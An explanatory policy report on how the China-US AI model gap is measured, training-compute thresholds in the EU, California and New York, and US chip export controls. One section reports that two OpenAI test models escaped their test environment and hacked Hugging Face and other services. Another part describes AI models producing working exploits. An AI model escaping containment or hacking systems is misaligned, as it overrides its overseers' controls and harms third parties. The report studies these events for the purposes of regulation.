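Those results also show why percentage gaps in the news can mislead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that fell from 9% to 6% in one month, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% by October. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 3% below GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics competitions and 44% below it on the software test. An average gap depends heavily on which tests are included, and it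 shrinks automatically as the leaders' scores approach 100%.

The gap has narrowed from 14 months in May 2024, but the trend since 2025 is unclear. UK AISI's figures show the gap shrinking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose by a month. That rise could easily be noise, since it comes from comparing an average over almost three years with one over five months.

### Kimi K3 and after

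Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The release dates make this look plausible, since GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only 7 days before K3 and Fable 5 only 37 days before, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

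K3 was further behind on broader tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it comparable to GPT-5.5, which was then almost three months old, and below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

Kimi K3's hacking results were weaker still. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, the best models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and K3 never did.

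K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Chinese developers are evidently making their models bigger as well as more efficient, although training compute depends on active parameters, not total parameters. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising. The performance effect gives companies a reason to buy more compute, because the same number of chips can now produce a better model.

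Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index. In June the gap on that index was 9 points, as yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), with the best open model, GLM-5.2, at 51 and Fable 5 at 60. The index may have changed in between, but these figures don't suggest that the leaders' advantage is shrinking.

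A lag of 93 days is compatible with a wide gap in points because the lag measures the age of the matched model, which was not necessarily the best available. The lag also grows after a release, because the follower's model stays the same while the leaders release new ones.

### Why followers are closer than their compute suggests

If efficiency grows sixfold a year (g = 6), a lag of eight months implies that the leader has 3.3 times the follower's compute. Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 differ by a factor of 11. Measurement problems may explain part of the discrepancy. Closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true frontier is further ahead than public scores show, and the compute estimates for closed models are uncertain. If the true lag were a year, the leader would have 6 times the follower's compute at the same g, or 10 times if efficiency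 grows tenfold a year.

Followers also get help that the formula leaves out. They can distil leaders' outputs, and they know which approaches have already worked, while a leader has to run the failed experiments too. This help lets a follower stay close behind with far less compute, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because a follower that has caught up has nobody ahead to learn from.

Once a follower releases a model's weights, other people can use it without paying to train their own. Nearly all of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag is also roughly the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and becoming generally available. UK AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.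 In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

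## Training-compute thresholds in law

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, Chinese open-weight models that trail the American leaders by a few months, each took roughly half as much computation to train as the EU's threshold and about a twentieth as much as California's. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models are below California's threshold too. Anthropic wants to cut that threshold to a tenth of its current level, but a training run at the lower threshold now costs roughly $6 million, which many companies could afford.

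### The rules in December 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to establish for a new model, so the Act presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

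The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation and doesn't require a new statute.

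California has a higher threshold and less flexibility. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

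Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a frontier model. State officials can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature has to pass it.

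*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded the law, was more cautious about relying on one measure. It described training compute as the most attractive threshold available at reasonable cost, but said it worked best combined with other measures.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, including a $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks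 and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | In force | Compute threshold | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Since August 2025 | 10^25 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 | $500 million |

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The bill would replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Its requirements grow with the size of the developer and include model cards (public descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza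 Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on keeping models contained during tests. The bill is still pending. A competing draft has circulated in Congress since at least October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote the draft and that it would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems.

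### What a run at each threshold costs

Two years ago, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $125 million in H100 time. The same run would have cost $170 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation.

If rental prices have kept pace with the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar, which comes to 2.2-fold over two years, the costs of crossing each threshold have changed like this:

| Basis of the estimate | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
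|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, H100s at 40% utilisation | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| Late 2024, at DeepSeek-V3's rate | $17 million | $170 million |
| Late 2026, from the first row | $6 million | $56 million |
| Late 2026, from the second row | $8 million | $77 million |

Training in 8 bits could cut the cost of a training run by up to half. But memory and packaging have been in short supply, so chip rental prices may not have fallen as fast as the chips improved. For a company training its first large model, salaries, experiments and failed runs could easily cost more than the final run.

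The amount of hardware needed for a training run has also shrunk. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP that needs 3,200 H100s would need about 800 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or 11 racks, in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer could train entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation, which is optimistic, three racks would be enough.

Better algorithms add to the savings, but they also reduce the training compute that the thresholds measure. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP and $125 million to train in late 2024. If algorithms improved threefold a year, an equally good model today would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and about $6 million. Many more developers could afford to train it, yet it would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model and only just meet the EU's presumption.

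Some legislators tried to include cost in the definition. The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. On the lower estimates above, a 10^26 FLOP run would have qualified in 2024 but not in 2026, because a developer would now need about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million. The bill would also have raised the dollar threshold with inflation every year. As hardware prices fell, it would have exempted increasingly large models, which avoids covering cheap models but makes it easier to miss capable ones.

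### How many models cross

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 had become the first a little over two years earlier. Epoch AI also projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning made a similar forecast in their 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* by extrapolating growth in training-compute spending and how developers divide it between larger and smaller models. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected each year to add more models than the one before.

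Those totals are far higher than the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues suggested regulators should pick out. The comparison is slightly unfair because the forecasts count every model ever to cross the threshold, including ones that developers have since withdrawn. The burden of supervision depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. A developer with five models can reuse most of its safety framework for each, so 30 models from 12 developers are much easier to supervise than 30 models from 30 developers.

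Both forecasts start from outside estimates of the compute used to train closed models, and Anthropic says that estimates for its own models are typically too high. If the estimates are too high, the number of models above the thresholds would still grow, but later than forecast. For example, if the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the true figures are half the estimates, models would cross each threshold six months later than forecast. The forecasts would be less accurate still if developers with better algorithms increased the size of their runs more slowly.

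A count of models above a compute threshold doesn't show which of them have the capabilities the threshold is meant to detect. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act if a provider released it in Europe today. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index, but the presumption doesn't apply to it because it was trained with just over a quarter of the compute. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, which have improved a lot since 2023, but it uses a fixed compute threshold to detect those capabilities.

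A provider of an old, weak model could try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission could designate K2.5. But these corrections are made one model at a time, which is manageable for a dozen models a year and much less so for a hundred, especially since providers have to notify the Commission only of models above the threshold and it has to find the others itself.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026 is the clearest evidence so far that California's threshold misses important models, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases, total training compute was considerably lower than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to Jared Kaplan, and Sam McCandlish made the same point publicly that day.

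Developers normally keep these figures secret. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy. He also expected the problem to get worse, because as AI systems take over more of the work of improving algorithms, models could advance faster without much larger training runs.

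An earlier sign was Epoch AI's speculative estimate that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. If that is right, the leading model on the market was already below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model when Newsom signed the law a month later. The new disclosure is much better evidence because it comes from a company that knows how much compute it used.

It is also less precise than a regulator would want. Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so a frontier model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one at 2 × 10^25 would both fit the description. It covered only released models, while the charts published the same day included three unreleased ones, from August, September and November, as 机器之心 points out. Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks that Claude Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 are probably above the threshold and that several earlier Opus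 models are below it.

Another gap is how compute is counted. The figure includes post-training, but it is unclear from SB 53's text whether it also includes the compute used to generate training text with other models or to train teacher models, which can add a lot. For example, a model whose own training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and whose teachers took another 8 × 10^25 is below the 10^26 threshold if the teachers are excluded, but reaches 1.4 × 10^26 if they are included. Nesov speculates that one recent Opus model learned partly from the much larger Mythos 5. If Anthropic leaves out such teachers when it counts compute, part of the apparent efficiency comes from the counting method, but the legal problem remains as long as the law leaves them out too.

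Nothing in the disclosure suggests that any important Claude model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a model can use "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP and still be several times over 10^25. The case against the EU's threshold depends instead on models like V3.2 and K2.5, which were a few months behind the frontier. For now, the EU's threshold seems to miss the best models behind the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 also misses some frontier models.

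How long a compute threshold remains useful depends partly on the size of the largest models. Nesov guesses that training Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and a threshold at that level would only just cover the training run. After a year of further progress at the same pace, an equally capable model would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

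People who want international agreements based on monitoring large clusters worry about the same arithmetic. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them is supervised. A second commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure doesn't reveal.

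### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish's practical example of a missed case is from July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing, one public and one unreleased, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The intrusion extended to accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face noticed it.

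The hack was close to what supporters of SB 53 had in mind when they asked for incident reports, but the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

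McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. That could well be part of the explanation, because SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models and merely encourages them for smaller ones. A company that counts as a frontier developer because of its largest model may therefore have no duty to report incidents with its second-largest.

But the law has a second hurdle that has nothing to do with compute. It requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", and the list of these is short:

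- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

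A hack that injures nobody and does moderate damage meets none of the first three conditions, whatever the size of the model. The fourth might apply if the models deceived OpenAI, but models can escape a badly secured test environment without deceiving anyone. Even if the threshold had been 10^25 FLOP in July, OpenAI might still have had no duty to report. The incident is a good argument for changing SB 53, but a weaker one for changing its compute threshold.

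### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that compute serve only as a first filter for deciding which models regulators examine. With such a filter, missing a strong model is much worse than flagging a weak one, because regulators can clear the weak model after examining it but never examine the strong one. The threshold should therefore be low, and the review that follows should require little effort.

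The EU's system resembles this design fairly closely. It has the lower threshold, allows rebuttals and can add models that the filter missed. SB 53, by contrast, applies its frontier-model duties only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no official can exempt a weak model above that threshold or add a strong one below it. Anthropic's disclosure therefore undermines California's use of compute much more than the use that Heim and Koessler recommended.

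It does count against them on one point, their expectation that better algorithms would erode a threshold gradually and give regulators time to adjust. President Biden's executive order adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. Three years later, most new models from one of the leading developers are below it, and some of those have been the most capable available. The threshold seems to have gone from being above every model to being above many of the best ones, without a period in which it clearly distinguished the most dangerous. This is partly because reinforcement learning raised capabilities with relatively little compute, which was hard to foresee in early 2024.

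Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that thresholds as governments had implemented them were shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk. Her main argument was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A legislator who sets a threshold is therefore claiming to know which abilities will appear at which scale, and nobody has been able to predict that well.

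Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models kept outperforming much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller because Meta trained its model on more text. Applying the usual formula to the two developers' published figures gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama took roughly a fifth of the compute. A legal threshold set between those two figures would have covered Falcon but not Llama, the better model.

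Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Events have supported Hooker's argument that compute thresholds miss models they should cover, and sooner than most defenders of thresholds expected. Her stronger claim, that compute is a poor guide to risk, is less well supported. Falcon and Llama came from different developers in different years, and compute is still informative when the methods are similar. Anthropic's most capable public models also seem to be among its largest, if Nesov's guesses are right. McCandlish regards computing resources as an important foundation of AI development, but he objects to judging a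 model only by the size of a single training run. He wants rules that also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

### The dispute between 10^25 and 10^26

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25, for models from large developers. That is a tenfold reduction about 2.6 years after Biden signed his order, in October 2023. It would keep the threshold at the same level of capability if efficiency had improved 2.4-fold a year, which is near the bottom of the plausible range of 2- to 5-fold for finished models. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP in June 2026 are therefore at least about as capable as those trained with 10^26 in October 2023, and possibly more capable.

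That calculation supports 10^25 only if the purpose is to catch a fixed level of capability, but SB 53 has a different purpose. According to its findings, the state needs to follow "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. By that standard, 10^26 is too high, because it misses models that advanced the frontier, and 10^25 may be too low. The right number could be 3 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^25. Choosing among them would require the training-compute totals for individual models, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

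David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the opposite case. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he put the compute of leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that developers of much less capable systems would have to comply with rules meant for the frontier, and that rich companies could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

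Anthropic's disclosure came four days later and casts doubt on the factor of a hundred. If frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below them. Sacks's figure better fits the very largest runs, and perhaps the next generation. Nesov guesses that a large model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But a law that applied only near 10^27 FLOP would not cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

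His point about cost is stronger, and cheaper hardware makes it stronger every year. At about $6 million, a run of 10^25 FLOP is within reach of a well-funded startup today, and if the recent trend continues it will cost under $3 million by late 2028. Many of the models that cross will be nowhere near the frontier. A revenue test like SB 53's would protect the startups, and Anthropic's proposal is limited to large developers. How such a test changes the outcome is easiest to see with a few invented cases, here for the fuller duties that California reserves for large developers:

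| Developer | 10^26 and $500 million | 10^25, no revenue test | 10^25 and $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company, model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Bank with $5 billion in revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| New company with little revenue, model at 3 × 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

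A revenue test is most likely to impose needless duties on large firms for which AI is a sideline, such as the bank. These firms can afford compliance more easily than startups can, which answers much of Sacks's objection about small firms. The last row shows the drawback: a new company can raise the money for a frontier model years before it has $500 million in revenue, and until then California would require only transparency and incident reports from it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expressed doubts about general tests of company size for similar reasons.

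Sacks also suspects Anthropic's motives and has accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American agencies that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing doesn't necessarily let incumbents capture their regulator, and that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. McCandlish answers that the lower threshold would probably hit Anthropic harder than most of its competitors. The company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models fall between the two thresholds, although it can't see anyone else's totals. Even if the rule brings more of Anthropic's models into scope, it could still cost a smaller competitor a larger share of its budget.

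How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on what the law requires of companies above it. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the law sets no safety standard for releasing a model, and that the audits under another recent California law are voluntary. With requirements like these, a company that is wrongly included has to do some extra paperwork.

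California may soon require much more of AI developers. In November 2026 the state recommended independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended powers to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also announces baseline standards for all AI developers. If the recommended duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a company that trains a model for $6 million could spend more on outside testing than on training. At 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt.

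## Export controls on chips

Chip export controls are based on a chip's rating rather than developers' counts of their own operations, so a better algorithm can't move a chip below the limit as it can move a model below California's threshold. The weak point is how the rules define a powerful chip. The US government has tried several definitions since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that score just under the limit while keeping capabilities the definition didn't measure. Limits on how many chips China can make or buy have held up better. Huawei's expected output for 2026 has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no recent gain in chip design comes close to closing that gap.

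### How the rules rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, adopted its current measures in October 2023. It published them in the US government's official journal, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

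The formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulates because each one is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia already counts both in its published speeds, so TPP is the published speed times the bit length. BIS uses the theoretical peak without sparsity. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,824, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832.

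Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. Only silicon made on nodes of roughly 16 nm or finer counts towards the area, so designers can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from older nodes.

For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 limits are:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
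| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| At least advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| At least advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Without the density test, a company could avoid the licence requirement by splitting the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and connecting them in the customer's server. With the test, each smaller chip still needs a licence because its density is still 19.4. To avoid the rule altogether, a designer has to spread the performance over more silicon. At a density of 3.2, matching one H100 would take about 4,950 mm², roughly the area of six H100 dies, which makes unrestricted chips expensive to produce in quantity.

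Multiplying by bit length is meant to stop a chip's rating from depending on its number format. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and the two changes cancel. They don't cancel on Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin:

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

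BIS rates each chip at the number format that gives it the highest total processing performance (TPP), so Rubin's TPP is 140,000, or 8.8 times the H100's. For a developer who still trains in 16 bits, Rubin would be only four times as fast as the H100.

TPP can also understate how useful a chip is. Because the formula multiplies operations per second by bit length, it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but Nvidia's 4-bit training runs suggest that the 4-bit operation can be worth nearly as much. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 could perform about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 4-bit ones. A developer who learned to train mostly in 4 bits would get more useful work from that chip, but its TPP would stay the same. Low-precision training therefore weakens TPP limits, even though the formula corrects for number formats. Buyers of unrestricted chips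 get the same benefit, so low-precision training doesn't narrow the gap between them and buyers in China.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia's published specifications show how its chips for China followed the rules. Link bandwidth here is the total in both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
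|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

The first rule, issued in October 2022, applied to chips whose speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and whose links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Both thresholds closely match the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100. Chips below either threshold could still be sold to China, so Nvidia cut the H100's links to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold the result as the H800.

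BIS was presumably counting on slow links between chips to hold back large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The links did slow training, but software made up for much of the loss. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, it sent each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation. Its chips still averaged a third of their peak 16-bit throughput.

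The 2023 rule dropped the link test and adopted TPP and performance density, which brought the H800 under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much of an H100's arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of 2.9 are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so it avoided even the requirement to notify BIS. The rule did not limit links or memory, and the H20 has the H100's full link speed and about 20% more memory bandwidth.

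How much performance the H20 lost relative to the H100 depends on the workload. When a model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters serves a single user, memory bandwidth limits speed, and the H20 can generate about 67 tokens per second, compared with the H100's 56. When hundreds of users share the chip, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and the H20 can generate at most about 2,500 tokens per second in total, compared with 16,500 for the H100. Long conversations improve the H20's relative performance because they require more reading from memory.

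Reasoning models and AI agents produce long texts, and reinforcement learning requires generating many of them. The H20 therefore became more valuable as AI methods changed, even though its hardware stayed the same. A buyer could also link eight H20s in one server, for a combined TPP of about 19,000, more than a single H100's, and 768 gigabytes of memory.

As chips improve, fixed limits also start to cover weaker classes of product, such as gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, which is over the limit, so the company made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

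In December 2024, BIS (2024) imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with compliance required from December 31. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of area, a threshold that every type of HBM then in production exceeded. However, it applies only to HBM sold separately, not to HBM already joined to a processor. Chinese buyers could therefore keep importing H20s with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached, while Huawei could no longer buy the same memory for its own chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the package's stated aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, which helps explain this difference in treatment.

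The Trump administration briefly closed the remaining gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia, in a letter rather than a published rule, that the H20 and any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth now needed a licence. Nvidia began work on a replacement with cheaper memory, the RTX6000D. Reuters reported that its bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a new limit of 1,400. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration allowed H20 sales to resume three months after the halt.

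### The H200 decision

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

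BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, is just within these limits. The B200 exceeds both.

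This rule is harder to design around than its predecessors. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the total TPP of a product shipped to China can be at most half of what US customers have received of the same product. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no US sales, so Nvidia could not ship any to China under this limit.

The 50% cap is also the first of these limits to apply to the total number of chips shipped. It applies to each product separately, though, so a company with two eligible chips gets two allowances, and there is no ceiling on China's total purchases. Exporters must report each chip's memory capacity and link bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figures, but the rule sets no maximum for either. A licensed buyer can link as many H200s as it has obtained.

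Exporters also must certify that sales to China won't delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from US customers. The certification does not mention HBM, which has been in shorter supply than processor wafers. A memory shortage caused by H200 exports would break the rule only if it delayed a US order.

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries were approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips amount to at least about 880,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly Huawei's total expected output for the year.

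Few H200s seem to have arrived in China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The most prominent supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China.

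The government had already restricted sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, restated that exporters have needed a licence for these sales since November 2023, wherever the branch is. But a foreign company could still buy the chips itself and rent them to Chinese companies.

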